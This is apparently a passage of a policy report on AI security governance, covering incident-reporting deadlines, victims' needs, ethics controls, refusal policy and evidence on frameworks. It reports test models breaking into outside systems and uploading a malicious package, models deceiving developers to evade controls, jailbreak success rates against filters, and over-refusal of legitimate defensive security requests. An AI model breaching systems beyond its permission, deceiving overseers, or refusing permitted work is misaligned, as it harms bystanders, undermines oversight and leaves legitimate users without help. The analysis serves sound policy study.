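Several laws set deadlines for actual incidents. The table compares these deadlines across four sets of rules and omits the rules' other duties. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but it explains how signatories can meet the AI Act's binding duty to report serious incidents.

| Rules | What starts the clock | Time allowed for the first report | Who receives it |
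|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer becomes aware that someone is exploiting a flaw in its product, or of a severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | A national incident response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA |
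| SB 53 (California) | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour report a suitable authority such as the police |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | The developer determines that a safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | The new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |

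Both sets of EU rules also require later reports. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the final report on an exploited flaw is due 14 days after a fix or workaround is available, and the final report on a severe incident is due a month after the 72-hour notice. Signatories of the Code send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

This staged approach is sensible because reports serve more than one purpose. In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) argues that policymakers who want to harmonise reporting rules should tie them to public policy purposes. A warning to other potential victims has to arrive within hours, even if it is incomplete. A report meant to improve safeguards can wait until investigators know what went wrong. California's single 15-day report comes too late to warn other potential victims and may come too early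 to help improve safeguards.

Most of these rules would have done little about the summer's breaches. California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke this and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach probably met none of these conditions. New York's law follows California's closely, so its shorter deadline may seldom matter. The Cyber Resilience Act protects the manufacturer's own product, so it would apply when attackers exploit a flaw in an AI app, but not when a developer's model attacks somebody else. The Code's five-day deadline fits these breaches best, if the AI Act covers breaches during testing, which lawyers dispute.

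All four deadlines also start only when the company learns of the incident. Suppose a model breaks into a hospital's server on 1 March and the developer discovers this on 30 July. Under a 15-day rule, the report is due on 14 August, 166 days after the breach. Cutting the deadline to 72 hours would make the report due 12 days earlier, while discovering the breach within a week would make it due 144 days earlier. A company can avoid having to report at all by not looking for breaches, so legislators should require developers to review the logs of risky tests within a fixed time and make failing to do so a violation in itself.

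None of the four requires near-miss reports, although the Cyber Resilience Act lets people submit them voluntarily.

Victims may have reporting duties of their own. If the wholesaler's email assistant leaks customers' personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation normally gives the wholesaler 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. The United States plans a similar rule for critical infrastructure under a 2022 law. Operators would have to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA expected to finish the rule by September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), but the rule was still waiting for White House review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). CISA has meanwhile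 added more detail about attackers' techniques to its reporting form.

These reports from victims would be a useful check on developers. A hospital can report that someone entered its network on 1 March, but it may not know that the intruder was an AI model in another company's test. The developer has the transcript of the test but may not realize that the server its model entered was real. An agency that received both reports could match the dates and addresses.

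### What do the victims get?

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the federal practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". This is slightly unfair, since one of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties and another includes a channel for reports from outsiders. But the practices are voluntary and addressed to the organisation whose agent caused the harm.

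The binding rules don't fill the gap, since every report in the table goes to a public authority. The Cyber Resilience Act separately requires manufacturers to inform affected users of their products, but Hugging Face was breached as a bystander, not as a user of OpenAI's product. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law, which encourages frankness but means a victim couldn't simply ask the state for a copy.

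A victim needs to know quickly which of its systems the agent entered, when, what the agent read or changed, and whether it left anything behind. Often only the developer can answer, because the transcript records each command. A good rule would require developers to contact the victim within 24 hours of discovering the breach, which is shorter than most deadlines for telling the government. It would also require them to hand over the relevant part of the transcript, though they could remove details of the test. The rule should also cover near-misses in which an agent found a way into a stranger's system but didn't use it, because the weakness is still there.

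Sometimes the developer won't know who the victims are. In one of Anthropic's cases, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where anyone might have downloaded it. The developer then has to contact the people who run the repository first, because they can remove the package and may be able to tell from their records who downloaded it.

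## How can ethical standards be built into security governance?

A secure AI system can still treat people badly. A clinic's booking assistant could resist every attack and still offer later appointments to patients who write poor English, or keep patients' medical details for years. Most people would agree that this is wrong, but an instruction to "be fair" is too vague for an engineer to build or an auditor to check.

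Two international statements of principle are the usual starting points. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, last revised in 2024) has five principles, which cover shared benefits, human rights (including fairness and privacy), transparency, security and safety, and accountability. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions endorse them, including the European Union. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) has ten principles, which overlap heavily with the OECD's. Neither document is legally binding. Because both treat security as one principle among several, a security team can't assume its concerns always come first.

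### From principle to check

Turning a principle into something checkable takes four steps. Someone writes a requirement specific enough for a system to fail it, chooses a control to meet it, decides what evidence would show that the control works, and names a person who must act if it doesn't. The clinic might do it like this:

| | Privacy | Fairness | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Protect personal data throughout the system's life | Avoid discriminatory results | A person or legal entity is always responsible |
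| Requirement | The assistant sees only the current patient's records, and the clinic deletes conversations after 30 days | Patients with the same need wait equally long, however well they write English | The clinic can trace any booking and correct a mistake within one working day |
| Control | The database enforces the limit, and a program deletes old conversations every night | Fixed questions determine urgency, and staff handle unclear requests | The assistant has its own account and a log it can't alter, and patients have a number to call |
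| Evidence | Attempts to get another patient's records fail, and a search for a 31-day-old test conversation finds nothing | Test requests in fluent and faulty English get similar appointments | Staff can reconstruct 20 random bookings from the log |
| Responsible person | Data protection officer | Head of patient services | Practice manager |

Fairness is the hardest of the three to test. Suppose testers send 500 requests in fluent English and 500 similar ones in faulty English, and the assistant offers an appointment within a week to 80% of the first group and 74% of the second. The true gap is probably between 1 and 11 percentage points. If the clinic allows a gap of five points, it can't yet tell whether the assistant has passed. Testing more requests would settle that. But whether a five-point gap is acceptable is an ethical decision that can't be settled by testing, and the patients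 who would wait longer should have a say in it.

The last row of the table matters because UNESCO wants people or existing legal entities to be responsible at every stage, so the clinic can't blame the assistant. Similarly, one of GAO's policy options is a senior role for managing the privacy risks of AI.

The same control can often serve both ethics and security. When a clinic deletes old conversations with patients, it protects their privacy and leaves attackers less to steal. A log that lets a patient challenge a cancelled appointment also helps investigators after a breach. In 2024 the OECD added to its AI Principles that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that behaves badly. Any incident plan needs to provide for those steps too.

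But the same controls can also cause conflicts. The log contains patients' details. Explaining exactly why a filter blocked a message helps an honest patient rephrase it, but also helps an attacker get round the filter. UNESCO accepts that transparency may have to give way to privacy, safety or security in some cases, but doesn't specify which.

### A framework with five stages

Radanliev, Santos and Ani (2025), in *Generative AI cybersecurity and resilience*, propose a framework that places ethical and security work side by side throughout a system's life:

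1. In design, the team looks for places where attackers could get in, and assesses the risks to personal data.
2. During implementation, it tests the system in a sandbox, trains it to withstand attacks, and reviews it for bias.
3. Monitoring combines simulated break-ins with audits of the system's decisions and checks that users still consent.
4. For compliance, the team keeps logs and follows the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, data protection law and the rules of its own sector.
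5. Feedback means repairing known flaws, testing again and reassessing fairness, after which the cycle restarts.

A third strand, on adoption, covers what users need and whether they find the system useful. The framework's best feature is that ethical work begins in design. The clinic can easily choose fixed questions before it builds the assistant, but switching to them afterward would mean rebuilding and retesting it.

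The framework is based on a literature review. Radanliev and colleagues searched four databases for work published between January 2019 and September 2024 and found 1,526 records. After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, they kept 112 articles and 12 white papers and grouped their themes. But the paper lists only 77 references, so a reader can't identify all 124 sources or repeat the analysis. It also describes regression, forecasting and expert interviews as part of the method but reports no results from them.

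In a separate analysis of publication data, Swansea University ranked first in generative AI research. Radanliev and colleagues find this result unconvincing and suspect an error, because another chart from the same data showed the United States in the lead. They were right to report the problem, but both charts could be correct, since a country can lead without having the top university.

A review like this can identify the problems researchers discuss and the remedies they recommend, but it can't show that the remedies work or that the framework should have five stages. Radanliev and colleagues acknowledge that the framework still needs testing in particular sectors over time. Their search ended before most companies had deployed agents, and the framework has no step for limiting what an agent may do.

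It also doesn't explain what to do when two tasks in the same stage conflict. During monitoring, for instance, a team has to watch for malicious inputs and respect users' consent, but an attacker won't consent to being watched.

### A test for conflicts

UNESCO's answer is to assess each case in context. Any limit on a right must have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. Courts use a similar proportionality test, which comes down to four questions:

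- Does the measure have a legitimate aim?
- Does it actually help to achieve that aim?
- Would something less intrusive work as well?
- Is the benefit worth the harm?

The test requires whoever wants the measure to give reasons that others can check. Many bad measures fail the second or third question before anyone has to argue about values. But people can weigh the same benefit and harm differently, so the test doesn't produce an answer by itself.

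### Should developers keep users' prompts?

A developer that keeps prompts can connect the harmless-looking steps of an attack split across several messages, which it may miss if it only scans each message as it arrives. Logs also help investigators identify the people an attacker targeted, whose interests matter too even though they never agreed to the developer's privacy policy.

People tell AI systems about their illnesses, debts and business plans, which makes stored conversations a tempting target for attackers. Security researchers have particular reason to worry because an unknown flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026). Crowdfense, a security company, therefore searches for flaws only with models on its own machines.

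Misuse is also rare, so most of the people a detector flags will be innocent. Suppose ten of a million daily conversations are attacks, and the detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of other conversations. It will flag nine attacks and about 1,000 innocent conversations, so more than 99% of the flagged conversations that staff read will be private and harmless.

A privacy impact assessment is a good way to decide how to monitor conversations and how long to keep them, and UNESCO wants such assessments to cover social and ethical effects as well as legal ones. The developer might decide to have software scan every conversation, let staff open only flagged ones, record each time they do, and delete unflagged ones after 30 days. Once a year, it would check how old the logs were when they exposed real misuse. If ten days would have been enough in nearly every case, it should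 shorten the period. This check can't justify a longer period because the developer can't look for misuse in logs it has already deleted.

### Should security tools require identification?

Banning an anonymous attacker achieves little, because the attacker can open another account. If a developer knows who its users are, a ban is harder to evade and the police have somebody to question. Asking for identification seems at least as justified for a tool that can break into a hospital's computer systems as it is for a bank account.

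Identity checks are more likely to exclude some honest researchers than others. Some lack a passport that the developer accepts, and others have good reason to stay anonymous because they investigate spyware used by their own governments. Guariglia (2026), testifying for the EFF, warned that the June executive order could give advanced security tools to companies in good standing with the administration and leave others exposed.

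Checks also take time. *Fuck your AI safeguards* (techtipsy, 2026) describes how Claude's safeguards stopped an engineer from using it to fix a flaw in their own product. An exemption would have required waiting several business days, showing an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention. This is one angry account, but the complaint is reasonable because the engineer already controlled the product.

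Asking an engineer to prove that they control a website would be less intrusive than asking them to prove who they are. The AI developer could ask them to place a certain file on the site, as many services already do. This wouldn't be enough for the most dangerous tools, because an attacker who has broken into the site could do the same. Developers could therefore require identification only for tools that attack live systems, and accept a recommendation from a university or a recognised security group when a researcher can't safely use a passport.

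Rejected applicants need to be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the first decision, and to get an answer by a set deadline. Developers should also publish how many applicants they reject by country and size of organisation. Otherwise nobody outside the company could tell if, for example, it approved most large American firms and rejected most small African ones.

### When should a model refuse?

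A working attack can help an engineer confirm that a repair holds, but it can also help a criminal break in. Anthropic's public models therefore block most cyber work, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), although the company is trying to reduce mistaken refusals. A model can't identify the person typing, so an attacker can easily claim to be a researcher.

Researchers reply that they can't defend a system without studying attacks on it. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, told InternetUA that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it.

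Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often AI models refuse legitimate requests from defenders. They collected 2,390 such requests from an American competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. The three models they tested refused 12.2% overall, from 6.6% for Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate was 43.8% for requests about hardening a system, which means closing off ways into it.

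Students who said they had permission were refused more often than everyone else, 21.8% of the time against 11.6%. When the researchers reworded those requests to remove the statement, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, so the statement seems to have caused much of the increase. A model has good reason to ignore a claim it can't check, but here being honest about having permission made refusal more likely.

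All three models date from 2024, and the study counted vague answers as refusals. It included no malicious requests, so it can't be used to estimate how many attacks the same caution would have prevented. Newer models may do better, but the problem remains. Even vetted researchers told InternetUA that the same request could get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. Some now use open-weight models instead, which have no vendor to monitor misuse. A refusal that drives honest users to such models may fail the second question of the proportionality test.

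Developers should measure and publish how often a model answers dangerous requests and how often it refuses legitimate ones. Outside researchers could help write the test requests. Permission should come from the user's account, where the developer can verify it, rather than from a sentence in the prompt. Vetted defenders also need a quick way to appeal refusals, because a correct decision three days later is no use to them during an attack. A person should answer each appeal within an hour and add wrongly refused requests to the test set.

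Security researchers also face a legal problem. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that none of ten US state bills on frontier AI includes a safe harbour that would legally protect people who do AI-assisted security research in good faith. One of them, in Michigan, would require large developers to treat a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model" as a critical risk. The bill doesn't regulate researchers, but it probably gives developers another reason to refuse borderline requests.

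In January, HackerOne, which connects companies with people who find flaws in their systems, introduced a voluntary safe harbour for testing AI systems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It protects researchers only at organisations that adopt it. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI chooses its outside testers through an application process, and that some may work for it only five to ten hours a year. A company that selects its testers is less likely to hear from researchers whose scrutiny it would rather avoid.

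### Should the best models stay restricted?

Restricting access to a model keeps a dangerous ability from some attackers while defenders prepare, and developers can lift the restriction later. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 September Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being.

One argument for openness is that restrictions don't last. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) reports that a Prague company used a much smaller, cheaper model with better software around it to reproduce the few cyber abilities of Anthropic's model that outsiders could verify.

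Whoever controls the best models has the power to find flaws in everyone else's software, and the rest of the world has to trust them to report those flaws instead of using them. Guariglia pointed out that nothing in the June order ensures that the government won't hoard and exploit the vulnerabilities it finds through early access. In The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group, says "we wouldn't know" about harmful abilities while the government's testing framework stays unpublished.

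The withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June is a good case to apply the proportionality test to. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic* that more than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to reverse it. In their *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, they accepted the aim of protecting critical infrastructure but argued that other models, including a Chinese one, could do what had alarmed officials, and that Anthropic was already working on the problem. If they were right, the withdrawal failed the second and third questions. Many of them work for companies that use or sell AI security tools, so they weren't neutral, but the government published no evidence that could be used to check their claims.

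According to the letter, any regulation should also be scientific, democratic, transparent and no stricter than necessary. To help meet the last condition, a restriction could expire after 90 days unless whoever imposed it publishes evidence that it still keeps a dangerous ability from attackers. That evidence will be hard to produce once a freely available model has the same ability.

This rule should apply only to models that run on the developer's servers. A company should never publish weights just because a deadline has passed. Aspen Digital, a policy organisation, proposes a shared norm for early access called "Responsible Advanced Access", modelled on the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. That practice gives both sides predictable duties, which would be better than each developer inventing its own rules.

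### What can compliance show?

If the clinic meets every requirement in its table, an auditor can conclude that it followed a process and that the assistant had certain properties when tested, but not that the assistant is ethical. The fairness test compared fluent with faulty English, so it wouldn't detect whether the assistant misunderstands patients who describe their symptoms indirectly out of embarrassment. The clinic could add a test for that, but only after someone had thought of the problem.

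A system can also pass every test and serve a bad purpose. A government could make a named official responsible for software that tracks journalists, and the software could be secure, fully logged and equally accurate for all ethnic groups. Better controls would only make the tracking more effective. UNESCO therefore asks first whether the aim is legitimate, and rules out mass surveillance and social scoring (rating people by their behaviour). Tests of a system's properties cannot show whether its aim is legitimate, so someone with the authority to reject the project has to consider this before design begins.

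Compliance is still useful. A clinic that has to produce evidence will find some problems it would otherwise have missed, and a patient with a complaint can point to a written promise. The danger is that discussion stops once the clinic is certified, especially if the people who chose the tests never asked the patients what worried them.

### Who sets the standard when societies disagree?

Broad principles attract wide agreement partly because they leave the difficult choices open. Two countries can both endorse privacy while one lets the police search prompts without a warrant and the other forbids it. Many democracies would regard China's rules on AI content as censorship. UNESCO's preamble acknowledges that poorer countries have had too little voice in the debate on AI ethics, so even a standard that most governments accept may reflect the concerns of a few.

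Developers now decide much of this. When a company in California sets a refusal rule or a retention period, that policy applies to users in countries whose voters and legislators had no part in it. One advantage is that a company can refuse to help a government that abuses its citizens. But the company's executives are accountable mainly to its investors.

UNESCO treats human rights as a minimum and leaves room for different choices above it. Experts can work out how to measure a gap in waiting times or the error rate of a misuse detector, but elected bodies should decide how large a gap or how many intrusions to accept, after hearing from the people affected. This approach won't satisfy governments that reject the minimum, and no international body can force them to accept it.

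Governments should find it easier to agree on cyberattacks than on speech or privacy, because almost all of them object when someone breaks into their hospitals' computer systems. Countries could share minimum rules for testing models and reporting breaches while keeping different rules on how long a company may store prompts. Those storage rules still affect security, since detecting an attack may depend on stored prompts. A country should be free to choose shorter retention, but it should expect to detect fewer of the attacks that start on its territory and harm people elsewhere.

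## What evidence is there that these frameworks reduce risk?

A governance framework can reduce the risk of incidents and losses only if it covers the threats an organisation faces, the organisation follows it, and the controls it requires work. For example, a wholesaler might adopt a standard that covers prompt injection well, but the standard will make no difference if the wholesaler never limits what its email assistant can access.

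There seems to be no published study showing that following an AI security framework reduces an organisation's breaches or losses. Many studies examine what the frameworks cover, a few examine whether organisations follow them, and a growing number test individual controls. The lack of evidence doesn't mean the frameworks fail, as they are still new. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is less than four years old, and most guidance on agents is at most about a year old.

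### Do frameworks cover the known threats?

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the NIST framework "leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed". Five researchers read three documents line by line: the NIST framework, a toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, and the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). They recorded a "security concern" wherever following the text as written could weaken security, and rated its likelihood from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4. They found 136 concerns, and four industry experts checked some of them.

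The percentage for each document is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{H + E}{N} \times 100\%$$

where $N$ is the number of concerns the researchers found in it, and $H$ and $E$ are the numbers they rated high and extremely high risk. So 69.23% is the share of NIST's recorded problems that the researchers considered serious, not the share of known threats that NIST leaves out. A document with a single flaw, a serious one, would score 100%. A document with 100 flaws, half of them serious, would score 50% and look better.

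The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its table of concerns by severity lists 17 of 28 as serious for NIST (61%) and 19 of 30 for the UK toolkit (63%), but its headline figure for the toolkit is 80%. Its chapter on ALTAI repeats the counts that the table gives for NIST.

The individual concerns are more useful than the scores. The UK toolkit recommends but doesn't require that organisations map where their data goes, and it calls for "appropriate" technical measures against bias without defining the term. The researchers agreed closely on what counted as a concern. But they finished in May 2024, two months before NIST published its Generative AI Profile, and they acknowledge that the toolkit and ALTAI were not meant to be security standards.

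A better way to measure coverage is to have one group list the threats and another check the framework against the list. GAO did roughly this for privacy. It asked a panel of experts to identify the main privacy risks of AI, then found that the White House budget office's guidance to agencies didn't fully address them, according to HSToday's *GAO: Gaps in Federal AI Privacy Guidance Prompt Call for OMB Action*.

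Many other comparisons come from people with a rival framework to promote. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) faults MITRE ATLAS for lacking an assessment procedure and OWASP's list for lacking a method covering a system's whole life. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) compares existing approaches with its own on eight dimensions, and marks NIST's framework down for having no rules a machine can execute. These criticisms are accurate, but a catalogue of attacks isn't meant to be a procedure, and people who choose the dimensions can usually choose ones that favor their own proposal.

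### Do organisations follow them?

Adoption appears patchy. In the survey mentioned earlier, only 47% of organisations had security controls specific to generative AI. Surveys like this probably overstate adoption, because a manager can truthfully report having a control that covers only one system in ten.

A US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit of the Defense Department shows that a large organisation can have an AI policy for four years without everyone applying it. The department has promoted its "Responsible AI" approach since 2022, and by February 2026 it reported 378 uses of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence: Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (October 2026) found that the office in charge still had problems with staffing and with coordination across the department. GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. EconoTimes'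 *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said no requirements for their system matched the department's principles, and that three weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. Ten selected cases can't give a rate for all 378 uses.

In November, GAO's *Cybersecurity: Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance as They Refine Zero Trust Architecture* found that federal agencies also hadn't fully followed older security guidance on "zero trust", an approach in which a network checks every request for access, including requests from users already inside it.

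*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) used a language model to play four roles, such as executive and system owner, and scored 120 of its responses when applying the NIST framework to difficult lending cases. This is an inexpensive way to find confusing passages in a framework, but it isn't evidence on adoption because it can't show what real managers do when they are short of time and money.

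### How do outsiders rate the developers?

Independent groups also grade the safety policies of AI developers. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could improve a good deal by adopting practices already in use. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+.

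Both ratings are somewhat out of date, because Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. They also rely heavily on what companies publish, which favours companies that write a lot. Nobody has shown that a higher grade predicts fewer incidents, and the two companies with the best grades both had models break into other organisations' systems in 2026. That doesn't prove the grades wrong, since companies that search their records and publish what they find will look worse than companies that do neither.

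### Do the controls work in tests?

Evidence on individual controls is much better. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested filters that screen the inputs and outputs of one of Anthropic's models. On 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak attempts, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of ordinary users' requests by only 0.38 percentage points, but required 23.7% more computation. Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system, and within days four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge. The filters therefore make attacks much harder but won't stop every determined attacker.

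AISI found a similar improvement between two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across a whole category of harmful biological requests on the earlier model, and more than seven hours on the later one. Seven hours is a real obstacle for a casual attacker, but hardly one for a government. Safeguards on everyday products also still fail. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* describes a covert test in which investigators got viable attack plans from four AI platforms despite their guardrails. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) identifies the platforms as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

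Testing a whole framework is harder than testing a filter. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an attempt to do so at a security conference in October 2024. Two teams, drawn from the 30 best performers in an earlier NIST exercise, attacked AI products from four companies and judged how useful NIST's Generative AI Profile was for planning the attacks. Wired's *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* (Knight, 2025) reports that the teams found 139 new ways to make the products misbehave, and that some of the profile's risk categories were too loosely defined to be much use. More frameworks should be tested this way, because the exercise took three days and the people who tried to use the profile found its faults.

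Tuscano and Pagna Disso (2026) tested a plan for responding to generative AI incidents. They sorted the incidents into six types, wrote a playbook based on NIST, MITRE and OWASP guidance, and had practitioners from universities, finance and technology companies try it in simulations. The practitioners scored its usability at 86.4 out of 100, compared with about 68 for an average product. Agreement between raters was 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The practitioners also resolved the simulated incidents faster than with baseline procedures. According to press coverage in January, evaluators also felt more confident and had clearer roles.

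These results are a good reason to try the playbook, but they are much weaker evidence than a measured fall in losses. People often feel more confident after training, even when it doesn't help. High agreement means that two people put an incident in the same category, not that the category helps them choose the right repair. The faster resolution times are the best of these results, but the organisers decide when a simulated incident starts, while a real one may go unnoticed for months. If the organisers also built the simulations around the playbook's six types, they left out incidents that fit none of them, which are the most likely to cause trouble.

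Some evaluations collect only predictions about whether a framework will help. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), for example, asked participants about the "potential" of its framework to improve outcomes. Their answers may help to improve the framework, but they don't show whether it improves outcomes.

### Why is it so hard to measure the effect on losses?

Comparing breach rates at organisations that do and don't follow a framework can overstate the framework's effect, because careful organisations are more likely to adopt one. Suppose careful organisations have a 2% chance of a breach each year and careless ones 6%, whether or not they follow a framework. If 80% of adopters are careful, against 30% of non-adopters, then 2.8% of adopters and 4.8% of non-adopters will have a breach each year. The adopters' breach rate is 42% lower, even though the framework has no effect.

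Incomplete incident records can hide a framework's benefits. Microsoft warns that many organisations haven't set up their AI systems to record the signs of an incident, so they may first hear of one from customers or social media. Suppose a firm has ten incidents a year and notices three. It then adopts a framework that cuts incidents to six and improves monitoring so that the firm notices five. Its recorded incidents rise by two-thirds, even though it has become safer.

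Threats also change during a study. If a firm adopts a framework in January and attackers get a much better model in June, comparing this year's losses with last year's mixes the effect of the framework with the effect of the new model. The National Academies say that AI cyber capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure them, so researchers can't simply adjust for the growth in the threat.

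Even without these problems, a study would need many firms. If 5% of firms normally have a serious AI incident each year and a framework reduces that to 4%, researchers would need about 6,700 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. No study of an AI framework has come close to that size.

Many published statistics have no comparison group. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) found that 97% of organisations reporting a breach of an AI model or application lacked proper access controls for AI. But IBM studied only organisations that had suffered a breach. If 97% of organisations without a breach also lacked these controls, the figure would be no evidence that the controls help.

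### What older cybersecurity rules achieved

Researchers have measured the effect of some older rules. In 2003, American states began requiring companies to tell people about breaches of their personal data. Because states adopted these laws in different years, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) could compare states with and without one, using identity theft reports from 2002 to 2009. It estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

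That benefit is modest, and the study is about the best evidence available for any disclosure rule. It could compare states because consumers reported identity theft to a federal agency whatever their state's law required. Such a comparison is harder for AI regulation. California's law took effect a year before New York's will, but the same developers sell the same models in both states.

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme is the closest thing to a test of baseline certification. It certifies that an organisation has five basic controls, including firewalls, limits on user accounts and prompt security updates. *Basic Cyber Hygiene: Does It Work?* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) examined the networks of small firms and found that the controls worked well against remote attacks that use widely available tools. The British government also reports that organisations with the controls make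 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Some of that difference is surely due to selection, since a firm that bothers to get certified is probably more careful in other ways. But selection alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap, and the result agrees with the technical study.

Unlike most AI standards, Cyber Essentials names five specific controls, and assessors can check whether they are in place. AI systems without those controls are vulnerable, but the broader lesson for AI standards is that a short list of controls that organisations implement can do more good than a complete list that they don't.

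Researchers could also get better evidence about AI by planning studies in advance. OpenAI has promised subsidised training and technical help to water utilities and other small defenders. If more of them apply than the trainers can serve at once, OpenAI could decide the order by lottery. The utilities still waiting would then be a fair comparison group, at almost no extra cost. Such a small trial would have too few breaches to compare, but researchers could measure how many serious flaws each utility repairs within 30 days.

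### GAO's 16 policy options

GAO based its November 2026 list of policy options on published literature, interviews and a multi-day meeting of experts, so the options reflect informed opinion more than measured results. GAO presents them as choices to consider, not as recommendations. The table groups them by goal and includes difficulties that GAO's experts reported.

| Goal | Options | Reported difficulty |
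|---|---|---|
| Close gaps in guidance and practice | Harmonise cybersecurity requirements; share threat information better; close gaps on AI-related privacy risks; apply basic security practices better | Fragmented regulation and too little data sharing |
| Fill gaps in research | Study how to adopt AI safely for security; improve identity management for agents; expand AI testing environments | No widely accepted criteria for judging what generative AI can do |
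| Govern AI security tools throughout their life | Keep a rule-based or manual fallback for critical functions; require human authorisation for consequential actions; buy AI products according to risk; validate outputs before and during deployment; check that tools are worth their cost; create a senior role for privacy risks; restrict autonomous and nondeterministic AI in consequential functions until certified | Cost, and trouble fitting new tools into existing systems |
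| Strengthen the workforce | Keep up staff's skills in current practices; build expertise in AI | A shortage of people with AI skills |

Most of these options involve a trade-off. Requiring human authorisation prevents an AI tool from shutting down a hospital's network by mistake, but it slows the response to an attack that spreads in minutes. A fallback keeps a critical function running when the AI fails, but only if the organisation pays to maintain two systems and staff remember how to use the older one. Sharing threat information warns other defenders but may expose customers' data.

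Restricting uncertified AI involves the hardest trade-off. Attackers won't wait for certification, so a long delay would leave defenders with weaker tools than attackers have. But GAO found that AI security tools are hard to test and that there is too little data and guidance on using them, so defenders who install one now can't be sure it works.

Applying basic practices better has the strongest evidence and the smallest downside. It would have stopped the February 2026 attack, and it helps whether or not the attacker uses AI.

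### Do frameworks mostly produce paperwork?

Critics have good evidence that compliance can take up time without improving security. *GAO report spotlights industry's concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* (Geller, 2026) reports that representatives of three critical infrastructure sectors told GAO that conflicting and redundant rules made their jobs much harder. Companies have an interest in complaining about regulation, but the US government has the same trouble with its own rules. Federal systems need a security approval called an Authorization to Operate. *Outpaced*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the approval process as a major barrier to delivering secure systems quickly, despite decades of reform.

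Specific controls, by contrast, clearly help. *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Romero and colleagues, 2023) estimated that multi-factor authentication cut the risk of a takeover by 99.2% for Microsoft business accounts, and by 98.6% when the password had already leaked.

A control can reduce risk much less for a whole organisation than for one account. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its customers' answers about their security with their later claims. Organisations that used multi-factor authentication throughout were only 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack, because an attacker who can't take over an account may find an unpatched server instead. Organisations that automatically hardened their systems, which closes many routes at once, were nearly six times less likely to suffer one. These comparisons have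 the same selection problem as the insurance figures for Cyber Essentials.

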